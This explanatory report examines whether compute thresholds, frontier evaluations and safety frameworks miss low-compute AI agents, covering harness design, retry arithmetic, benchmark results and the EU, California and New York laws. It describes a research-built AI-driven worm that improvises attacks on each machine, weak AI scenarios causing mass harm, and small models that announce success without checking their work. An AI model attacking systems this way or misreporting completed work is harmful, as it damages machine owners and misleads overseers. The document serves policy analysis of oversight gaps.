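# Low-compute AI agents and the limits of compute thresholds and frontier evaluations

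## What are low-compute agents, and why might AI safety rules miss them?

A low-compute AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through its own actions and whose decision-making part took little or no computation to produce. It runs on an ordinary computer or a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Some agents contain a small language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large body of it. Others contain no learned model and follow rules that a programmer wrote.

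Legislators and companies wrote most of the rules for advanced AI with much bigger systems in mind. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and few organisations can pay that. To find out whether rules aimed at those few leave a dangerous gap in the oversight of everyone else, we need to separate several quantities that people often confuse when they call AI "small" or "cheap".

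### Agents and harnesses

An agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out, and repeats this loop until it reaches its goal or someone stops it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as an AI that makes plans, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. That definition fits the products that companies now sell as agents. Computer scientists have long used the word in a wider sense that includes any program that runs this loop, even one with fixed rules. The wider sense suits a question about harm.

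A language model alone cannot run the loop, because it only takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer surrounds it with ordinary software called a harness or scaffold. This software gives the model the goal, scans its reply for a requested action (such as running a command or opening a web page), performs the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists the parts of a harness as the loop, the tools, the management of what the model reads, and guardrails. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the harness as every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output. A competent programmer can therefore change what an agent can do by rewriting its harness, without retraining the model.

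### Training compute and test-time compute

A model consists of numbers, usually billions, called parameters or weights. During training, computers run the model on example text, measure the error in its predictions and adjust each parameter slightly to reduce that error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts.

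Each use of the model after training requires more computation, called inference compute or test-time compute. Researchers often measure it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. An agent uses more of it by reasoning for longer, or by attempting a task ten times instead of once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from using more inference compute and from refinements after the main training run, not only from larger models.

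For a standard language model, a short formula gives a fair estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats each time the model trains on the same text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the factor of 6. Running one token forward through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6 × N per token. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, and accepts any estimation method accurate to within 30 per cent.

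Take a model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶. The example comes to about a quarter of the European threshold and a thirty-seventh of the American one. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold, while the largest training set among the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion. Smaller models fall much further below the threshold. The Commission estimates 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for one with 3.8 billion parameters, which is less than a hundredth of the European figure.

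The formula needs a correction for many current models, which use a mixture-of-experts design. Their parameters are divided into groups, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. A model with 300 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, therefore has the same estimated training compute, 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, but it needs about ten times as much memory to run.

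A threshold on training compute does not count the compute an agent uses while running. Processing a token takes about 2 × N operations, so an agent that worked through a million tokens with the 30-billion-parameter model would use roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or one part in 45 million of the training total.

### What exactly is cheap?

Three kinds of system come up in discussions of low-compute AI: fixed-rule programs, small models in a harness, and large models that need little compute to run.

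Fixed-rule programs, or heuristic agents, need no training, so their training compute is zero. One example is a computer worm, which breaks into a machine, copies itself there and uses the new copy to attack other machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Its makers had chosen its methods of attack in advance, so it could not switch to new ones once the owners of vulnerable machines had repaired the flaws it relied on.

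Guan and colleagues then built a worm that can improvise, and ran it inside a sealed test network. It is an example of a small model in a harness. An open-weight language model from 2025, whose parameters anyone can download, chooses the worm's actions. The model had no further training and fits on one GPU. Models of this size contain less knowledge than large ones. One might correctly identify that a website's database is open to attack but fail to produce the exact command. The harness finds the missing technical detail and adds it to the text the model reads, so the model can devise a different attack for each machine it encounters.

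Large models can also be cheap to use, though not to train. Epoch AI points out that a mixture-of-experts model costs less to run than a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) of the same total size. Competition pushes prices down further. Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced text at roughly a fifteenth of GPT-4's early-2023 price, with comparable scores on many tests. A hobbyist can build an agent on such a model for very little money. But if the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model, the legal duties apply however low the price. If the agent reaches the model over the internet, the company hosting the model can also monitor the traffic and cut the agent off.

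Only the fixed-rule programs and the small models in a harness are therefore low-compute. A compute threshold measures the compute used to train a model before release, not the compute used each time it runs. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student needs little training compute partly because the teacher has already been trained. The European Commission leaves the teacher's own training out of the student's total, so a capable student can legally count as a small model. The total does include compute used to generate training text that is not publicly accessible.

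Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calls a model low-compute if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters, because cheap hardware can increasingly run models of that size. In data on more than 5,000 open models, the model size needed to average 35 per cent across six standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that test scores are an imperfect guide, since developers may tune models to do well on the tests without making them more useful. But even if real progress is much slower than the scores suggest, a fixed number of FLOP would correspond to more ability each year.

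### The three safeguards

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies requirements to a model or its developer. A frontier evaluation is a test, usually run around release, of whether one of the most capable models of its time can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published commitment to use specific safeguards once its own models show certain dangerous capabilities.

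Each of these starts from a large model or from the company that made it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes three ways capability now arises after training: more test-time compute, harnesses, and compression that lets models run on consumer hardware. Ansari still regards thresholds as a useful first screen, as do many of their critics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says training compute has advantages as a measure, since developers can estimate it before they build a model and outsiders may be able to check it. It advises against using training compute alone, because compute does not measure how people distribute and adopt a model and so predicts risk poorly.

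These are good reasons to expect that some agents will escape the rules. They leave open how much damage an escaping agent could do.

### The humble rock

*Consider the humble rock*, a post by pleiotroth on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned with AI safety publish, argues informally that the damage could be very great. Pleiotroth observes that people who prepare for street fights worry about knives, although an attacker is much more likely to pick up a brick or a bottle. Similarly, people associate poison with cyanide, although overdoses of ordinary painkillers are far more common. The least capable tool that suffices is used more often than the most capable one because more people have access to it.

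Applied to AI, the argument has three premises. First, killing a large share of humanity takes less ability than defeating humanity and running the world afterwards. Second, systems with only the lesser ability will arrive earlier and be more numerous. Third, the means of destruction already exist or soon will. Pleiotroth mentions engineered pathogens and weapons that armed forces hand over to software they do not understand. If these premises hold, most AI disasters would come from incompetent systems with access to powerful tools, and few from highly capable systems that scheme. A system could cause such a disaster without surviving it. Pleiotroth adds that the human survivors would probably fail to rebuild, but readers of the post immediately disputed this.

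The harm a low-compute agent can do depends largely on its tools. One reader imagined an agent with just enough skill to operate specialised biology software and have the product made, but no idea what to do next. In this scenario, the dangerous knowledge is in the software, and the agent only has to use it.

Pleiotroth concedes two points to those who worry more about highly capable AI. First, a competent maximiser, an AI that pursues a single objective without limit, would do far more damage. A 1-in-100 chance of one could be worse than a 1-in-10 chance of a catastrophe caused by a weak AI, because the maximiser would consume the rest of the universe as well as destroying humanity. Second, safety researchers may have more influence over whether anyone builds a maximiser than over whether careless people give weak systems access to terrible weapons, and it makes sense to work where one has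 influence. Pleiotroth therefore asks readers to revise their estimates but lets them decide whether to change their plans.

The post is weak evidence because it reasons by analogy and gives no frequencies for AI. The analogy also assumes the point that most needs support. Rocks are common in fights because they are easy to find in the street, but it is far from obvious that a weak agent could get weapons of mass destruction as easily.

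An incompetent system need not be a low-compute one, which also makes the argument harder to apply to safety rules. If a careless ministry connected a leading company's newest model to a missile battery, the result would fit pleiotroth's story, but the model would probably still exceed the compute thresholds and have been evaluated. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a later post in the same spirit, describes AIs slightly above human level that slowly develop a virus with willing human helpers while institutions fail to react. The incompetence in that scenario is mostly human, and the AIs would clearly be frontier models. Conversely, a small model in a well-made harness may be very good at one narrow, harmful job.

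The question for the rules is therefore narrower than pleiotroth's: which harms, from which agents, would all three safeguards miss? Compute thresholds miss an agent if none of its models took enough computation to train. Frontier evaluations miss it if nobody tested it or anything like it, and tests of larger models gave no warning of what it could do. Safety frameworks miss it if no company with such a framework made or hosts its model. A worm like WannaCry would meet all these conditions today, and WannaCry caused expensive disruption that fell well short of catastrophe. It is uncertain whether any agent could meet the same conditions and do harm on the scale that the safeguards exist to prevent.

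## How can an agent with little computing power act intelligently?

An agent can act intelligently with little computing power if something outside its decision-making part handles most of the task. Researchers proposed this idea decades before large language models existed and noticed some of the cases where it fails.

### Simon's ant and Brooks's robots

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996) describes an ant walking home across a beach. Its path looks irregular and complicated, but the ant has only a rough sense of where home is and deals with each pebble or slope as it reaches it. Simon hypothesises that the ant is simple and that its behaviour looks complex mainly because the beach is complex. A machine with similar senses and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, might behave much the same way.

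Simon extended the hypothesis to human thought, but he counted a person's memory as part of the environment, and much of what separates an expert from a beginner is in memory. The hypothesis therefore implies that a simple agent may manage expert work if the expertise is stored somewhere it can reach, not that it can do the work unaided. The ant also sees only a short way ahead, and Simon notes that it is easy to trap in long detours. Its rules suit a beach, where most obstacles have a way round and a wrong turn only wastes time.

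Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Their control system was built from layers that each connected sensors to motors, with no central program to map the room and plan a route. The lowest layer steered the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks argues that a robot can look at the room again whenever it needs information, so a detailed internal model is unnecessary and often gets in the way.

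That argument fails when an agent must act on something its sensors cannot currently detect, such as a room it left an hour ago. Brooks reports in *New Approaches to Robotics* that later robots in the same tradition used representations, plans, goals and learning, though not in the traditional way. A historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's clarification that the original paper had left room for partial models of the world.

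Simon's ant and Brooks's robots acted in the physical world, but the idea also applies to agents inside a computer. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for studying agents, partly because experiments there cost less. These environments also suit a simple agent better than a beach does, because a file stays where the agent left it and a command that fails usually produces an error message.

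### What the computer and the harness supply

Suppose an agent built on a small language model has to fix a bug that makes a shop's invoicing program fail 3 of its 40 automated tests.

An agent doesn't have to remember the state of its work, because the computer stores it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and even less on cheap hardware. But when an agent is writing a program, the disk holds the program with every change so far, and the agent can reopen whichever part it needs. A harness can also save a long output to a file and show the model a short preview. But shortening what the model reads carries a risk. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added components to a simple harness one at a time and found that compressing the agent's history could make it worse at writing whole programs.

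The computer also returns errors, so the model doesn't have to predict the effect of each change. It can edit a line, run the tests and see which ones still fail. Errors help most when they come early, as one of Simon's examples shows. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. But a solver can assign one letter at a time, work out what follows, and drop a guess as soon as a column doesn't add up. Trial and error then involves only 68 branches, because wrong guesses produce contradictions long before every letter has a digit.

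Feedback helps an agent only if the agent reacts to it. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that small models often repeat one action until the budget runs out, stop with files missing, or announce success without checking. The paper's harness, also called Mingbird, blocks repeated actions and inspects the files itself before it accepts that a task is finished. A follow-up study, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026), switched off only one rule against repetition. With a 0.75-billion-parameter model, the average score fell by 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 of the 18 tasks ended without any of the required files.

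Language models make mistakes in long calculations and when copying long passages, so the repair agent uses tools for work that must be exact. It only has to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. A search tool finds every line that mentions the tax rate, and an editing tool changes one of them without changing the rest. Hu and colleagues found that tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files were among the most dependable improvements to a harness. More tools are not always better, however. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case where an agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent after its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

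Retrieval supplies knowledge that the model lacks. If the bug comes from a recent change in a date library, the harness can find the relevant documentation page and add it to the text the model reads, much as the AI-driven worm's harness added technical details. The model must still recognise that the page is relevant and apply it correctly.

Finally, the harness can split a long task into short ones. To repair a program, for example, it can prompt the model to name the function that a failing test uses, then to explain the failure, and then to rewrite only that function. Each request involves little text and little planning, and the harness can check each answer before it sends the next request. This works well if a programmer has found a good way to divide the task, but a weak model may write a bad plan if it has to divide the task itself.

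### Retries and parallel copies

An unreliable agent can also try again. Let p be the probability that one attempt at the repair succeeds, so that 1 − p is the probability that it fails. If the attempts are independent, we multiply their chances of failure, and the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

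For p = 0.4 and k = 5, the chance of at least one success rises from 40% on a single attempt to 1 − 0.6⁵ = 1 − 0.078, or about 92%. Five copies working in parallel have the same chance as five attempts in a row, but finish sooner. Watson warns in *Beyond Compute* that models below a compute threshold could be less safe than they look, because they can make hundreds or thousands of attempts that each use little compute.

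The formula holds only if attempts fail independently. Suppose the model repairs half of all bugs with probability 0.8 per attempt, and never repairs the other half because it misunderstands something those bugs have in common. Its average success rate on a single attempt is still 0.4. Five attempts repair almost all of the first half and none of the second, so the overall rate is 0.50, not the 0.92 the formula gives. More attempts cannot raise it above 0.50. Varying the instructions, or using a different model for some attempts, can make them less likely to fail on the same bugs.

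The harness also needs a way to test whether a repair is correct. Without one, it can only pick one of the five proposed repairs at random, and the probability that the repair is correct is again 0.4. An imperfect test helps, but less than a perfect one. Suppose the test accepts every correct repair and one in ten wrong ones, and the harness stops at the first repair that passes. After up to five attempts, the shop has a correct program with probability 0.83. With probability 0.12, it has a broken program that passed the test, which may be worse than having no repair.

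The model's own report is a poor substitute for a test. In Wang and Huang's follow-up, 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the required files. In 85 of those 127, the program still exited normally, as it would after a success. A harness that relied on this signal would have made no further attempts.

### How much does a harness add?

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that a harness can let a model solve problems that the same kind of model cannot solve alone. In one example, the task is to decide whether a route leads from a starting point to a target in a network of points joined by one-way links. With a harness, the model only answers questions such as whether a link runs from point 7 to point 12, and it can look up each answer in a table.

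The harness does the rest by breadth-first search. It keeps a list of the points it has reached, queries the links from the newest ones, adds any new points to the list, and repeats until no new points appear. A route exists if the target is on the final list. The search needs at most N² queries, and its memory grows only in proportion to N.

Without the harness, the model must read the entire table and decide itself. Gai and colleagues prove that no model with a fixed number of layers and a size at most polynomial in the input's length can do this correctly for every network. This holds even if the model first writes out its reasoning, as long as the reasoning's length grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

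The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a conjecture that most specialists in complexity theory believe. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates can solve. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, it includes everything a fixed-depth language model can compute. Letting the model write a short chain of reasoning doesn't take it beyond TC⁰, because there are so few possible short texts that a circuit could check them all in parallel. NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Every problem in NL can be turned into a route-finding problem, so if the model could always solve route-finding, all of NL would be in TC⁰, which contradicts the conjecture.

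The theorem does not cover models that write long chains of reasoning, or whose number of layers grows with the problem. The clever part of the example is the search procedure, which a programmer supplied. The model only looks up entries in a table, so an ordinary program could replace it. The example therefore applies equally to heuristic agents, which can solve hard problems when someone has already found the right procedure.

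Gai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The harness arranged the model's calls in a tree, in which the model wrote many separate solutions and then repeatedly merged groups of them into new ones until a single answer remained. A single attempt was right about 31 per cent of the time, and a tree of 85 calls reached 43.6 per cent. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on records of the harness at work, to see if it could learn to do without the harness. The copy's accuracy levelled off near 36 per cent. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way matched the harness's accuracy, so in this case a somewhat larger model could replace 85 calls to a smaller one.

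In the same experiment, the results fell far short of what the retry formula predicts. The largest tree began with 64 separate solutions. If these were independent attempts with p = 0.31, at least one would almost certainly be correct. But some problems were much harder than others for this model, and the harness had no reliable way to identify a correct solution.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) compares harnesses on a wider range of work. GAIA's questions for general assistants require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five commercial models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In another, the same model takes turns as planner, actor and rater, so it can revise a plan that is not working. In the third, the model writes a complete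 plan without using tools and then carries it out.

The choice of harness changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. Those figures exclude runs affected by a software fault at the model's provider; counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst harnesses differed by only 6 points on the same questions. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness, but the results on the harder questions did not support this.

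The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the study, matter more for low-compute agents. On the easier questions, it scored 45.9 per cent with ReAct and 22.6 per cent with a fixed plan, which it had to write in full before starting. On the harder ones, it scored 42.6 per cent when a rater could send it back and 22.5 per cent with the fixed plan. ReAct had different tools, which makes comparisons with it less reliable, but the rater and fixed-plan harnesses had identical tools. A likely explanation is that a weaker model writes poor plans and needs a chance to correct them, although Starace did not test the cause. On the harder questions, averaged over all five models, agents that hit a tool error still reached the right answer 38 per cent of the time with ReAct, 57 per cent with the rater and 51 per cent with the fixed plan.

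The effect can be even larger for models small enough to run on a home computer. Wang and Huang ran five harnesses on one graphics card with 8 GB of memory, using tasks such as cleaning data and writing reports from records. With the 0.75-billion-parameter model, Mingbird scored 0.664 and the other four between 0.012 and 0.186. Many of the low scores came from runs that produced nothing. In the earlier *Mingbird* tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, 53 of 54 runs in rival harnesses stopped within two minutes, although they had at least ninety minutes.

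One reason to discount these numbers is that Wang and Huang both built the winning harness and designed the tasks. Another is that Mingbird's score with the smallest model was unstable, falling to 0.503 and 0.431 when they repeated the runs. They are also less sure than before why Mingbird wins. In the first study, they attributed 0.152 points to the checks on finished work, but in the second, switching those checks off had no statistically clear effect at any model size. A larger model still helped a great deal, since Mingbird reached 0.968 with 4.7 billion parameters.

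Studies of stronger models often find that the harness has a much smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of software repair, ran three strong open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between harnesses accounted for 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, compared with 2.7 per cent for models and 32 per cent for tasks. The harness mainly affected token use, with one model using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, likewise found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time. However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites gaps of 34 to nearly 48 points between two harnesses running the same model on a small set of software repairs.

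The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and found that an elaborate harness helped weak models most on routine repairs, where the steps are much the same each time. On open-ended projects, only the stronger models could make use of it. Improving the model can also raise scores substantially. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, compiles results in which GPT-4o solved between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent of a set of software problems depending on its harness, while a newer Claude model raised the score within a single harness from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent. A good harness can thus make an otherwise useless small model useful on structured work with checkable results, but none of these studies shows a harness enabling a small model to match a frontier model on open-ended work.

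### Where a harness does not help

Most of these mechanisms rely on quick and accurate feedback. Suppose the bug in the invoicing program affects only the annual tax report, and no test covers that report. The agent can write fifty repairs in an hour, but nobody will know which work until the end of the year. Such delays are common outside a computer. An agent that has to persuade people or wait for a laboratory result cannot test its attempts as fast as it can generate them.

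Retrying also requires the agent to be able to go back to the start. The repair agent can do this if it works on a copy of the program. If it works directly on the shop's customer records, one wrong command may delete them. If each attempt carries a 5 per cent risk of an irreversible mistake, the probability of at least one such mistake in five attempts is, by the same formula, 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A harness can reduce the risk with backups, as Mingbird does for files, but it cannot take back a payment or an email.

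Some tasks depend on a single difficult insight. If a model finds it once in a thousand attempts, it needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success, and a reliable way to recognise the right one. More attempts don't help if the model can never find the insight. Splitting the task doesn't help either, because one part still requires the whole insight and nothing short of the answer counts as progress. When Gai and colleagues tested QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematical proofs, they left out the hardest problems because the model almost never proved them correctly, so the harness would have had mostly wrong proofs to merge. Even on problems of medium difficulty, harnesses that made five to seven calls to the model gave no clear improvement over a single attempt, and only those that made 40 calls gave a clear gain.

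## What do compute thresholds cover, and what falls below them?

A well-made harness can turn a weak model into a useful agent without adding to the model's training compute, which determines whether the main AI safety laws apply. How much the laws leave uncovered depends on where each legislature set its threshold and on which computation developers must count.

### The lines in law

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds, presuming systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP regardless of the developer's revenue. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure the model and its hardware against intruders, and report serious incidents. The Act's explanatory recitals count all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including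 generating synthetic training text and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on selected examples).

A developer can try to show that a model above the European threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk based on, for example, its test results or number of users. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also set a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Developers of such models must provide some documentation, including a public summary of the training data, but don't have to test for dangerous capabilities.

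California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times higher than the European one for systemic risk. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts) or other material modification by the developer. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they release a model, give whistleblowers a way to raise concerns, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large developers, those with revenue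 above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York and Illinois have followed California with laws of their own. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats all three as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and revenue test for its main duties. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. The 10²⁶ figure comes from the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which required developers above the threshold to notify the federal government and share their safety test results.

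According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take that chip about a thousand years, and reaching 10²⁶ about ten thousand, so nobody crosses either threshold by accident or with hardware at home.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider training compute the best available measure for deciding which models a regulator should look at. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. Greater capability makes misuse more dangerous and leads more people to rely on the model, so its failures can do more harm.

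Other measures may track risk more closely than training compute, but regulators cannot get them in time. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before its release. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it normally ends up with a weaker model. Since compute costs money, the duties fall mostly on organisations that can afford them.

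They propose a limited role for the threshold. Crossing it should trigger notification, tests and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. If a regulator imposes precautions based on compute alone, the developer should be able to have them lifted once tests show they are unnecessary.

Under this design, the tests will clear a harmless model above the compute threshold, but they won't catch a dangerous model below it because they apply only to models above it. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they expect other regulation to address part of the problem. That is reasonable for fraud or defective products, because laws against those apply whatever tool the offender used. But such laws mostly take effect after the damage is done, so they are poorly suited to damage that could be catastrophic.

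### Hooker's critique and the known gaps

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a threshold to be fixed in law. One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023. Much smaller models soon outperformed it, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which by the usual formula took about a fifth of Falcon's training compute. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's critique misdescribes the laws, which use compute to identify models for further scrutiny and base the final judgment on later steps. They accept that the threshold will become outdated. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it over time, while evidence that models just above it are safe would be a reason to raise it.

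The reply is a good answer to the objection that compute measures risk badly, but a weaker one to the objection that the filter lets the wrong models through. The paper's own figures make that second objection harder to dismiss. It cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. With such improvements, the earlier 30-billion-parameter example, trained with 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would perform like a model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold even at the low end. The estimates date from 2023 and vary with the task, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

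Heim and Koessler nevertheless advise against counting fine-tuning, because scaling laws describe only the main run, fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the total, and later developers fine-tune the same model so often that nobody could keep the count up to date. The second reason has become weaker with the growth of reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, probably took less than a tenth of the compute of the main run, yet raised the model's scores far more than the same amount of compute would have in the main run. Epoch AI also reports that reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for the main run. A law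 that adds the two together, as the European and Californian ones do, counts an operation in reasoning training the same as one in the main run.

Measuring only the main run can give a misleading picture of a model's capability, as data released by Anthropic show. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to OpenAI's proposal that developers pace themselves by pretraining loss, the prediction error left after the main run. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. The figures appear in a Chinese news summary, ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss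 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A compute threshold that mostly measures the main run is open to the same error.

The European count also excludes test-time compute, because it ends at deployment, and fine-tuning by an outsider seldom counts either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 30-billion-parameter example, that is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, over thirty times the 1 per cent of training compute that Heim and Koessler give as typical for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to write scam messages falls far below that threshold.

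Legislators have seen the problem with distillation, so leaving it out is harder to excuse as an oversight. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before amendments brought the law close to California's, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Even that clause would have missed a hobbyist's student model. How much a follower gains from a leader's work is uncertain, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation, copied techniques and published ideas. All three let a follower reach a given ability with less computation than the leader used.

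### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the models below that figure include some that advanced the frontier of capability. Defenders of thresholds can therefore no longer answer that gaps in coverage affect only second-rate models because anything at the frontier would far exceed the line. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI systems to speed up algorithmic research further, even if training runs do not grow much.

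*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. A commenter notes that, given the word "most", the largest Claude models could still have crossed the threshold, and guesses that they did. That seems likely, and it would keep Anthropic within California's law, since one model above 10²⁶ makes a company a frontier developer. But duties that apply only to frontier models would not cover the company's models below the threshold, however capable they are.

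According to One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs*, Anthropic said in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Later that year, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its main training run than its predecessor had. Transformer attributed this partly to a chip shortage and partly to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and it expected main training runs to start growing again. If they do, the newest models may again exceed the threshold, but the more efficient methods will remain available to other developers.

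McCandlish also says that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, outside the scope of regulation. He refers to a California review on this point, probably the one that the state's Government Operations Agency completed in November 2026. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists that review's recommendations, which include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

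Compute was probably not the only reason the incident fell outside the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 also sets a high bar for the harm an incident must do before a company has to report it. A break-in that injured nobody could fall below that bar, however much compute was used to train the model. In his September 2026 order, the governor accordingly asked agencies how to widen the definition to cover loss of control and how to strengthen outside checks on developers.

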